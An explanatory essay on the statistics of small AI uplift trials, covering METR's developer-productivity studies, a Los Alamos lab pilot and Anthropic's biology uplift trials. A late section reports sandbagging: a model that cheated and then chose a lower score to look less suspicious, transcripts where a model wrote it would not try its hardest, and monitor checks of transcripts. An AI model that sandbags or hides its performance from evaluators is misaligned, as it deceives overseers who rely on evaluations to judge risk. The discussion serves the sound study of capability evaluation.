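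The researchers randomised AI access separately for each of the 246 tasks, so these tasks are not pseudoreplicates, unlike extra tasks in Project Fetch. Each additional task helps even out chance differences between the work done with AI and the work done without it. For claims about developers in general, though, the relevant sample size is the 16 developers.

The evidence for a slowdown was good but not overwhelming. The interval only just excludes zero, and the implied p-value of about 0.03 is well above Kelly and colleagues' stricter threshold. The developers knew which condition they were in, reported their own times, and chose the order of their tasks after the coin flips. They did not use AI in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings the researchers examined, so the trial measured the effect of allowing AI rather than of using it. Becker and colleagues considered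 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their own projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. They warned readers not to rely on any one of these, because the trial was too small to compare subsets of tasks reliably.

The result applies to AI tools that are now out of date. The developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers expected that better models might soon speed up people doing this kind of work. The study's design is still relevant, as is its finding that people who had used a tool for dozens of hours could be wrong about whether it made them faster or slower.

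### One developer's nineteen tasks

One of the 16 participants, the long-time maintainer of a JavaScript imitation of a web browser with about a million lines of code, published a record of their tasks. Over several weekends in March and April 2025, this developer worked on 19 tasks from the project's backlog, 9 with AI allowed and 10 without, for a total of 31.25 hours. Taken alone, this is a single-case experiment with the task as the unit of assignment.

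There are 92,378 ways to choose 9 tasks out of 19, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001, but the experiment still has little power. The confidence interval for the whole trial implies that log completion times varied around their predicted values with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If this developer's times were typical, 19 tasks could determine the effect of AI only to within a factor of about 1.8 in either direction, which is too imprecise to detect a 19% slowdown. For a one-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting a speedup, AI would have had to make the developer a little over twice as fast.

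Much of the noise comes from two tasks with AI that ran far over the developer's estimates. Finding out why some tests ran slowly took 4 hours and 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of an hour. Together they account for 27% of all the time the developer recorded. The developer wondered whether the researchers had been unlucky. If AI had made no difference to the times, about one in five of the possible assignments would still have put both tasks in the AI condition. A randomisation test allows for this automatically because it includes those assignments, but this also makes a single developer's result unlikely to be significant.

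The draw also left the two conditions with different kinds of work. Three of the 19 tasks were bundles of 8, 11 and 24 small issues, and all three were assigned to the AI condition. The order was also uneven, with AI allowed for six of the first ten tasks but only one of the last six. If the developer got faster with practice over those weekends, the tasks without AI benefited more. Participants chose the order themselves after learning which tasks they could use AI for, so it was not random. Randomising the order as well as the condition would avoid this weakness.

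A written record can explain a result, which a p-value can't do. The developer found that the AI's code didn't fit the rest of the project and had to check it repeatedly. Without AI, the developer only had to start the screen recording and write code without distraction, on a familiar project. Some of that concentration came from knowing that someone might watch the recording, so the weekends were probably not typical in either condition. The developer found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI but judged them no faster. The account is consistent with the slowdown in the whole trial, but the developer wrote it after learning that result.

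### When participants avoid working without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In reporting the results, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the data an "unreliable signal", mainly because more and more developers did not want to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

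In the raw estimates, from more than 800 tasks, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) thinks these estimates probably understate the speed-up. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

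Withholding tasks would not invalidate a randomisation test, because the developers decided what to submit before the coin flip. Among the submitted tasks, the two conditions still differ only by AI and luck. But the test's result would apply only to tasks that people were willing to do without AI, which are probably those where AI helps least.

METR also saw developers drop tasks after the coin flip. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to that condition. If people abandon the hardest tasks only when working without AI, the completed tasks in the two conditions are no longer comparable. The average time without AI then looks too short, and the benefit of AI looks too small. METR judged this a smaller problem than withholding tasks, but in a trial with one team it could easily be the larger one, because a single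 abandoned task may be a tenth of the data.

Timing tasks had also become harder. A developer who starts an AI agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't easily say how long either took. This problem mostly didn't arise in the early 2025 trial, because the tools then needed constant attention.

An outside analyst tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a speed-up of 6% across the published data. The speed-up was 12% for tasks the developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. The developer with the largest estimated benefit was 25% faster. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, TFD arrived at a speed-up of 20%. TFD deliberately leaned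 towards high values, for example by choosing the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. Even so, 20% may be too low, because the submitted tasks can't show whether the withheld ones include some that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2.

Asking people directly avoids the problem of missing tasks but brings back the problem of misjudgement. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, the same people gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew how far off the developers' estimates in the first trial had been. METR also notes that randomised trials may become more expensive as AI improves, since someone has to do the tasks without it. When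 AI reduces a 20-hour task to 2 hours, one measurement without AI takes as long as ten with it.

METR's possible remedies include shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade people to accept the conditions. Another is for researchers to set the tasks themselves, so that participants have none to withhold. Very small trials usually work this way already, and a developer that tests its own staff can more or less require them to do their share of the tasks without AI. A third is to assign each person to one condition for the whole trial, which would stop people from picking tasks with the coin flip in mind. But METR expects this design to drive away even more of the people who rely on AI and to have less statistical power.

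METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) piloted a design that avoids the objection to working without AI by giving every participant an AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active work to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

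Nobody in such a trial has to give up AI, and nobody can avoid a task. The comparison also measures how much a new model adds to what people already have, a question developers often face. Measuring how much either model adds over working without AI would take a separate comparison. Because each participant used only one of the two models, differences in skill between people no longer cancel out as they do when one developer works in both conditions.

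## A handful of people or teams per group

When each participant works in only one condition, the groups must be large enough for differences between people to even out, and in many safety-related trials they are not. RAND's 2024 red-team study, one of the earliest of these trials, compared two AI models with the internet alone. It spread its 15 teams over several attack scenarios, so each combination of scenario and condition had very few teams. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was significant. With so few teams, the study could easily have produced that result even if the models had helped moderately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a safety rating of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, and that trial had 8 to 10 people per group.

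### Three people against one

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology took part. All ten had internet access, and the researchers randomly chose five to also have ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Each person worked alone on a common three-day procedure and had to succeed at one day's work before starting the next. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

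Fisher's exact test, a randomisation test for yes-or-no results, measures how easily luck could produce this. If AI made no difference, the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. There are 252 ways to choose the five people who get AI. In 60 of them the AI group includes three of the four finishers, and in 6 it includes all four. A result at least this favourable to AI would therefore arise by chance in 66 of 252 cases, or 26%.

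| Finished with AI (of 5) | Finished without AI (of 5) | Probability of a result at least this favourable by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 26% |

Only the top three results would have been significant at the 5% level. The observed gap is 40 percentage points, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points in favour of the internet group to 73 points in favour of the AI group. If the true completion rates were 60% with AI and 20% without, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only 14% of the time, and it would show no lead for the AI group about as often.

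The researchers gave a second attempt to everyone who failed the first. According to the text, one more person in the internet group then succeeded, which would make two of five, but the paper gives the total as three of five. The table of individual results supports three, because it shows two people in that group finishing on their second attempt. One more person finished with AI, making four of five. An expert had guided people who got stuck, so these later totals partly reflect the expert's help.

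The researchers counted people as successful only if a final analysis detected the intended product, not just for finishing the three days. The analysis detected it for three people with AI and two without. The AI group leads by one person whether we count confirmed products or finishers after two attempts. If AI had no effect, that group would still lead by at least one person half the time.

### The case for description over power

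The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small for a significant result, but they think significance is the wrong goal. They argue for "description over power", meaning that an uplift study should mainly produce a detailed record of how people work with the AI and where they go wrong. In their view, people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a hypothesis test to be the study's main purpose.

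To get such a record, they recommend dividing the procedure into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In an ordinary sequence, researchers learn nothing about the third day from someone who fails on the first. If five people each attempt ten segments, the researchers get 50 observations and can see which segments are difficult. They also recommend counting each type of mistake and favoring objective measures, such as time taken, over an observer's impression that someone did well.

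The pilot did not use independent segments, but its table suggests what they could show. Across both attempts, participants failed nine times, eight of them on the second day, and nobody who reached the third day failed it. People with and without AI got stuck at the same stage, which the overall completion rates don't show. A future trial could measure that stage more finely.

Watching people can also uncover problems that nobody thought to measure. In early sessions, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT with video and audio, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Researchers don't need a control group to establish that a model makes this mistake. Participants found the video and audio distracting and ended up relying on text, so the researchers switched to o1 for the trial itself. They also saw that having models refuse to give specific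 instructions on operating laboratory equipment might be a safeguard.

The researchers' most practical argument is that an estimate of the uplift from o1 soon goes out of date, but knowledge of where people get stuck may last longer. They propose using one or more large trials to find the steps where AI helps, then turning those steps into a benchmark that developers can repeat on each new model.

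### What description cannot replace

Describing how AI changes people's behaviour still requires a comparison with how they would have behaved without it, which is as vulnerable to luck as a comparison of success rates. Suppose observers record 20 unrelated behaviours, each shown by half of the ten participants, and AI affects none of them. On average, about four of the 20 will still split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0 between the groups. An observer who has spent days watching the participants could probably think of a convincing explanation for each of these splits.

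Segments don't increase the number of people in a trial, just as extra tasks would not have increased the number of teams in Project Fetch. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from non-technical backgrounds completed many written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 people with technical backgrounds typically completed one longer task each. Repeated tasks reduce the influence of a lucky guess or a bad day. But unless each person works both with and without AI, the result still depends on who was in which group.

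A small group can also miss a problem. If AI leads one user in ten into a particular mistake, there is only a 41% chance that at least one of five users will make it.

The Los Alamos researchers say that measuring the mechanisms of uplift, as well as its size, would take groups larger than five. Their rule of thumb sets the size of the AI group at one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. The rule is loosely argued, since it is unclear why the probability of giving up should equal the frequency of the events the study needs to see, but it would clearly rule out a study as small as their own.

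They also argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. This is the weakest part of their case, because developers do have to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. That decision depends on how much AI helps as well as how it helps. The red-button problem shows one way a model can mislead people, but not whether those people would have done better with the internet alone.

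### The virology protocol trial

Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview counted faults instead of using an all-or-nothing outcome. Biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a plan, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reported that the 12 people using the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten people in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. Six people had only the internet. Mythos Preview also did the task five times by itself and averaged 4.0, so on this measure the people added little to what the model could do alone.

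Anthropic had set a benchmark for notable capability, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures in the group with the model. The group clearly missed it, since the best plan had two critical failures and all 12 people were therefore above 1.8. If at least half of all such biologists could get below 1.8 with this model, the probability that all 12 would fail to do so would be at most 1 in 4,096, so 12 people are enough when every result is on the same side of the benchmark. But the benchmark concerns how well people do with the model, not how much the model improves their work, and checking it does not require a control group.

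For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had registered two possible signals in advance: an average below 4.5 critical failures, or scores more than twice those of the control group. In February 2026, before the Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic consulted experts and tightened the failure limit to 1.8, saying that this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in practice. The argument is reasonable, since a plan with four critical failures does not work, but Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met the old limit.

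A trial of twelve people was too small to show whether the true average was below 4.5. If individual results had a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.0 to 5.6. The other signal in the Opus 4.5 trial was similarly uncertain. People with the model scored 1.97 times as high as the control group, just short of the required doubling. With 10 people in one group and 11 in the other, the interval for that ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6 if scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic also reported two different averages for the Opus 4.5 group, first 0.668 and later 0.61.

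Comparisons between models are harder still, because the groups had different numbers of days to finish.

| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

The three Opus models rank by how many days participants had, not by release date. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic said the unequal conditions might explain some of the differences, and the control groups offer some support for this. Dividing the scores Anthropic first reported by the stated uplift gives a control average of about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four. But the control groups were small and made up of different people, so chance could also explain the gap between their averages.

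The groups using Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both had three days, so the gap of 2.3 critical failures between them is more informative. If the standard deviation was 2, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 4.1. If it was 3, the interval runs from −0.4 to 5.0, which includes zero. Anthropic had already reported the same average for Opus 4.6 in February, so the two groups probably took part at different times. If so, nobody randomly assigned people to a model, and differences in recruitment could also have affected the result.

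The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence that two models are equally helpful. In another Anthropic trial, 20 biologists wrote research plans with or without a model. Those with a model scored about twice as high, but the results for Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from those for Opus 4.5. A comparison of two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. A trial of that size could therefore miss a large improvement from one model to the next.

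### Nine successes among 153 people

A larger trial doesn't help much if hardly anyone succeeds. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group, which had no AI, completed all the core tasks. Active Site, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities in biology and whose staff and collaborators ran the trial, wrote in its summary that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate from 5.2% to 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%.

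The calculation behind the confidence interval shows why so many participants gave so little precision. For the ratio of two success rates, the standard error on a logarithmic scale is approximately:

√(1/4 + 1/5 − 1/77 − 1/76) = 0.65

Almost all of the standard error of 0.65 comes from the small numbers of successes, 4 and 5, and very little from the group sizes, 77 and 76. It means the true ratio could be about 3.6 times higher or lower than the observed one. With a success rate of 6%, the trial would have needed about 730 people per group to narrow that to a factor of 1.5.

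The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a task that the control group finds easy leaves no room for uplift to show. Hong and colleagues' core tasks met that condition, but almost nobody completed them with AI either. A hard task reveals uplift only if AI makes success fairly common, which is difficult to predict. The experts and experienced forecasters whom the researchers surveyed expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the lower rates that actually occurred, a trial with five people per group would have had no successes in either group 54% of the time.

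Other outcomes in the trial were more informative because more people achieved them. In the core task with the most successes, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This second comparison deserves less trust despite its lower p-value, because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group. If AI influenced who stayed, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. People with AI also completed this task about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

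Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied the rate of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.) The estimate moved from a small disadvantage in the direct comparison, a ratio of 0.79, to a moderate benefit without any new successes, because the model assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks. That seems reasonable for related laboratory skills, but five tasks are too few to test it properly.

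Participants with AI also did better on the intermediate steps. A separate analysis estimated the probability that AI helped people get further through a task at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices make progress, but it does not show whether they made complete success, the outcome that matters most for the risk, more or less likely.

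### Why significant results exaggerate

Small trials also tend to overstate the effects they find significant. With five people per group, only a gap of at least 80 percentage points can be significant. If AI really raises the completion rate from 20% to 60%, the true gap is 40 points, so every significant result would show at least double the true gap, and the average would be 84 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens here because the result can reach significance only when chance inflates the gap.

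A trial with high power largely avoids this. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates that differed by 21.6 points. If that had been the true gap, the trial would usually have detected it, because an observed gap of about 12 points would have been significant. Significant results would have averaged about 23 points, only slightly above the true gap.

Far fewer people succeeded than planned, which made the same trial prone to exaggerating AI's effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result, a success rate 2.6 times as high. If AI had really doubled the odds of success, nearly every significant result would have overstated its effect.

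The same effect applies to scores and counts. Anthropic described the plans written with Mythos Preview as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but its text gives no p-value. In a standard two-sided test, a group of 12 and a group of 6 have to differ by at least 1.06 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true benefit were half a standard deviation, the result could be significant only if the trial overestimated the benefit by more than a factor of two. The result is a reason to believe that the model helped, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much.

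Exaggeration comes from selecting results, not from small samples themselves. If researchers published every trial and readers averaged them all, the overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out. It helps that the Los Alamos researchers published a result that was not significant. But readers can still introduce the bias by picking the most striking outcome, such as the pilot's 40-point gap on the first attempt, when the gap was 20 points both after two attempts and for confirmed products.

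An exaggerated result can also mislead the people who plan the next trial. A team that found an 80-point gap might conclude that another five or six people per group would be enough to confirm it. But if the true rates are 60% and 20%, the new trial needs roughly 20 people per group for 80% power. And if a larger trial of a later model then finds a gap of only 40 points, readers may think the new model helps novices less, when the first trial had overestimated the gap by chance.

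## What one success, or none, can establish

Besides comparing averages, a small trial can show that somebody can do a task with a model's help, which is often what people worried about a dangerous capability want to know. One participant's success is enough to show this. But it is easy to confuse this finding with the claims that AI made the difference or that almost nobody can do the task with AI, which need quite different evidence.

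### One success

If one participant completes a task with AI and the result is verified, at least one person can do the task with AI. This conclusion doesn't require a control group or significance test, and 99 failures by other people would not refute it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on what is possible. A single success doesn't show how much more is possible, or whether the ability would carry over from a test to real conditions.

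A success is evidence of capability only if the result is correct. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, staff measured the samples that participants handed in, but nobody can measure a written plan that way. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. When a written plan passes a trial, it shows only that someone can write a plan that graders approve. Mistaken approvals also become more likely as a trial grows. If graders wrongly pass 2% of unworkable plans, a trial in which all ten participants submit unworkable plans has about an 18% chance of at least one false success.

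### Whether AI made the difference

A person who succeeds with AI may not have needed it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four people completed the core tasks with AI, which proves that beginners can do so with the models of mid-2025. But five people succeeded without AI, so the trial gives little reason to credit the models for those four successes.

Anthropic faced this problem when outside experts tested Claude Mythos Preview. With the model's help, the experts consistently constructed harmful scenarios that were largely feasible. Anthropic gave this little weight because such experts can find credible plans without the model, and looked mainly at the experts' ratings of how much the model had helped.

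To credit AI with a success, we also need evidence that people fail without it. Suppose a researcher gives AI to one of 20 people, chosen at random, and only that person succeeds. If AI made no difference, the one success would still have gone to that person 1 time in 20, so the p-value is 0.05. If ten people have AI and ten do not, a single success in the AI group has a p-value of 0.5, because it would be equally likely to fall in either group if AI made no difference. That success proves someone can do the task with AI, but it is almost no evidence that AI helped.

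If many capable people outside the trial have already failed at a task, they can serve as a rough comparison group. A transcript may show the model correcting a mistake that had stopped the participant, but it can't rule out that the participant would have found the answer online an hour later.

### No success in n attempts

"Almost nobody can do this with AI" is a claim about a success rate, and it takes many attempts to support. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens in the others. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

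(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the treatment is harmless.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate (95% confidence) | Success rate at which the trial had an even chance of seeing no success |
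|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 21% |
| 5 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 26% | 7% |
| 30 | 10% | 2.3% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.2% |

One failure rules out almost nothing, and it takes 299 failures with no successes to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate down to 1%. For more than about 30 attempts, all failures, 3/n is a good approximation of this bound, where n is the number of attempts. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report complication rates of zero in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). It doesn't suit very small trials, since for five attempts it gives 60% instead of 45%.

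The bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, not the most likely one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Starting from the assumption that the new agent was probably similar to the old one, they estimated a risk of 0.02%, with an upper limit of 0.11%. The starting assumption matters even more with only ten attempts, because several assumptions that statisticians consider neutral give upper limits from almost zero to 24%.

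Winkler and his co-authors also warn that using a cautious figure can make a later calculation less cautious. Suppose a developer records 26% for a model with which none of ten people succeeded, and three of ten succeed with the next model. The new model would look hardly better than the old one, although the success rate may have risen from nearly zero.

Even these bounds assume that the participants were drawn at random from the people the claim is about. If they were less able than the people who might actually try, the true rate could be well above the bound, whereas if they were more able, the bound is probably safe. *Missing data as data* points out that a count of zero is stronger evidence when the sample includes nearly everyone in the population. If only 20 specialists in the world could attempt a task and 18 of them had tried and failed, only two would remain untested. No trial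 can test nearly everyone with access to a chatbot.

### Two trials in which nobody succeeded

In one of Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctoral-level training had up to 16 hours each to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if graders judged that at least one plan was both substantially improved by the model and credible enough to carry out, and if the results also stood out from those of earlier models. No plan qualified. All ten participants had access to the model, so the trial relied on the graders' opinions to determine whether it had made the difference.

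With no success in ten attempts, the upper bound is 26%, so the result is compatible with one in four such biologists being able to write a qualifying plan. If the true share were 10%, a trial of this size would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. That chance would be 40% if the true share were 5%, and 10% if it were 1%.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, with five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of AI. External experts graded the plans and found at least one critical gap in each. The bound for five attempts is 45%. Counting 15 people instead of five teams would lower it to 18%, but each team produced only one plan. The ten earlier failures can't lower the bound for Mythos 5 either, because people may succeed with a newer model where others failed with an older one.

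Anthropic also reports that all five teams settled on the same general approach. The bound could still be right if the model steers almost every team toward that approach, because future teams would then probably take it too and fail at a similar rate. But if the approach came from something peculiar to the trial, such as a shared briefing, the five failures are closer to one observation than five, and they provide little evidence about how a team that tried something else would do.

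### From failure to inability

An inability argument holds that a model is safe because nobody could cause serious harm with it. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers had until then relied mainly on such arguments to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe. When the evidence is a trial in which everyone failed, the argument has five premises:

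1. The participants tried to succeed.
2. They were skilled enough with AI to get what the model could offer.
3. They had enough time.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. The graders would have recognised a success.

If all five are true, people like the participants can do the task with the model no more often than the upper bound. If any is false, the failures may have another explanation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the general point that poor performance does not necessarily mean a system lacks the underlying ability. A claim that a model can't do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking", according to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026).

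**Effort.** Paid volunteers may not try as hard as someone with a strong motive, and some may be reluctant to do their best on a harmful task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, most participants in the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. The researchers cite this as a reason to trust that nobody cheated, but it also raises doubt about whether everyone tried hard. Most of Hong and colleagues' participants came to nearly every session, and those with AI averaged 23 prompts a day, so most clearly made an effort. Still, the main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

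**Skill with AI.** This premise has the most direct evidence against it. In the novice study, the best model working alone scored 0.49 on one biology benchmark, while novices with access to several models scored 0.25. On another, the scores were 0.61 and 0.42. If users do worse than the model they are using, their failures are a poor guide to its limits. Researchers call it under-elicitation when a test fails to bring out an ability the model has. There were exceptions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions on which the novices scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21.

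Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and some hardly used the AI at all. Heavier users did not do significantly better at the one task the researchers examined, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. The researchers suggest that good results may require more prompting skill than participants had.

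Anthropic's trials partly answer the objection. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also had the model attempt the scenario task alone with additional software tools, and it failed too. In the Mythos 5 trial, every team had an experienced user. Yet Anthropic reports that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes scientific expertise, AI expertise and often several rounds of revision, and that performance falls quickly when users steer the model badly. Anthropic used this to argue that impressive test results may not carry over to ordinary use, but it also means that five teams may have failed at something a more skilled team could do. Anthropic expects that better prompting and software could fix some weaknesses its testers found, such as invented citations.

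Sixteen hours is short compared with the months that a determined group could spend. In the novice study, people worked for up to 13 hours on a task, and on most benchmarks scores rose over time for those with AI but barely changed for those without it. A trial that stops early may therefore miss successes that AI would have made possible later. If a person has a 5% chance of success in each 16-hour stretch, the chance of at least one success in ten stretches is about 40%. The real figure could be higher if people learn as they go, or lower if they keep making the same mistake. More time does not guarantee success, however. Very few of Hong and colleagues' participants finished, even with eight weeks and unlimited attempts.

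A model can hold back by refusing a request or by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. To prevent refusals, Anthropic gave the participants in both trials a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to decline harmful requests. Sandbagging is harder to rule out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites research showing that developers can train a model to imitate the abilities of a weaker one.

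For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts from its automated tests for signs of sandbagging and other odd behaviour, and a researcher read the 20 it flagged. In one, the model had cheated and then chose a lower score to look less suspicious, which is close to sandbagging. The checking model flagged none of the 597 transcripts from the helpful-only version. By the rule of three, it would have flagged fewer than about 0.5% of such transcripts if Anthropic had checked them all. But it might have missed a model that hid its intentions well, and the transcripts did not come from the trials with people.

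The same check on Mythos 5 flagged eight of 1,700 biology transcripts from the helpful-only version. In six, the model considered refusing but decided to make a proper effort. In the other two, it wrote that it would not try its hardest on a dangerous part of the task. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have affected its conclusions much, partly because the answers did not seem worse than usual. The participants had also used an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic had not directly compared its performance with the final version's.

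**Grading.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The equivalent question here is how often graders would reject a workable plan. If they recognised only half of all workable plans, the 26% bound for the Mythos Preview trial would apply only to the plans they recognised, and up to 52% of participants might have written a workable one. The result also depends on the pass mark. Hong and colleagues cut the required result for one task to a fifth of its original level after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. Anthropic counts a plan with a critical gap as a failure, but the participant who wrote it might notice and fix the gap while trying to carry out the plan.

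Graders also judged the results of the Mythos Preview trial consistent with those of earlier models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. *What Lies Beyond Perception* argues formally that a judge can establish that two things differ but not that they are the same, because the difference may be too small for the judge to detect.

The stricter inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) addresses some of these objections. It requires the model to fail even after developers have trained it specifically for the test tasks. If that training works, it deals with both clumsy prompting and a reluctant model. The argument also requires testers to be about as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies. Ten participants can hardly meet that requirement if thousands of people might try, because the most inventive of those thousands will probably outdo the best of the ten.

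### When the best performer matters most

Suppose 1% of the people who might attempt something harmful could succeed with a model's help. A trial of ten such people would usually produce no successes. But if 300 such people try independently, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. When a single success would be a disaster, a success rate too low for a small trial to detect can still be dangerous.

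Averages can mislead in such cases. Suppose everyone who uses one model writes a plan with two fatal flaws. Of those who use another model, 95% write plans with four fatal flaws and 5% write plans with none. The first model has the better average, 2 flaws against 3.8, but only the second lets anyone succeed. A benchmark that a single plan could meet, like the one for the scenario trial, would suit this situation better than the average number of failures, which Anthropic used in its virology protocol trial.

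The fewer people take part in a trial, the less likely it is to meet a one-success benchmark. If one person in ten could succeed, a trial of five would probably find no success, while a trial of 30 would find at least one 96% of the time. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by keeping the trial small. To prevent this, the developer can state in advance what success rate it wants to rule out and recruit enough people to do so. Ruling out 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 attempts without a success.

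The best result in a small trial is also a poor estimate of the best that anyone could do. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten people scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2.

The best performer matters less if only a handful of people would ever try, or if the harm comes from many ordinary users each doing a little damage, as with fraud. The person who does best with AI may be the one who needed it least, so a study of uplift has to compare the best people with AI to the best people without it. Unequal group sizes can distort that comparison. Even if AI has no effect, the best of 12 people will on average beat the best of 6 by about a third of a standard deviation. If the researcher assigned people to the groups at random, a randomisation test on the gap between the two best scores accounts for this.

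## Generalising from a few cases

Suppose a trial has shown convincingly that AI made four teams faster at ten tasks each. Readers will usually also want to know whether AI would speed up those teams' other work, and whether it would speed up the people a decision is about, such as programmers in general or anyone who might attempt an attack.

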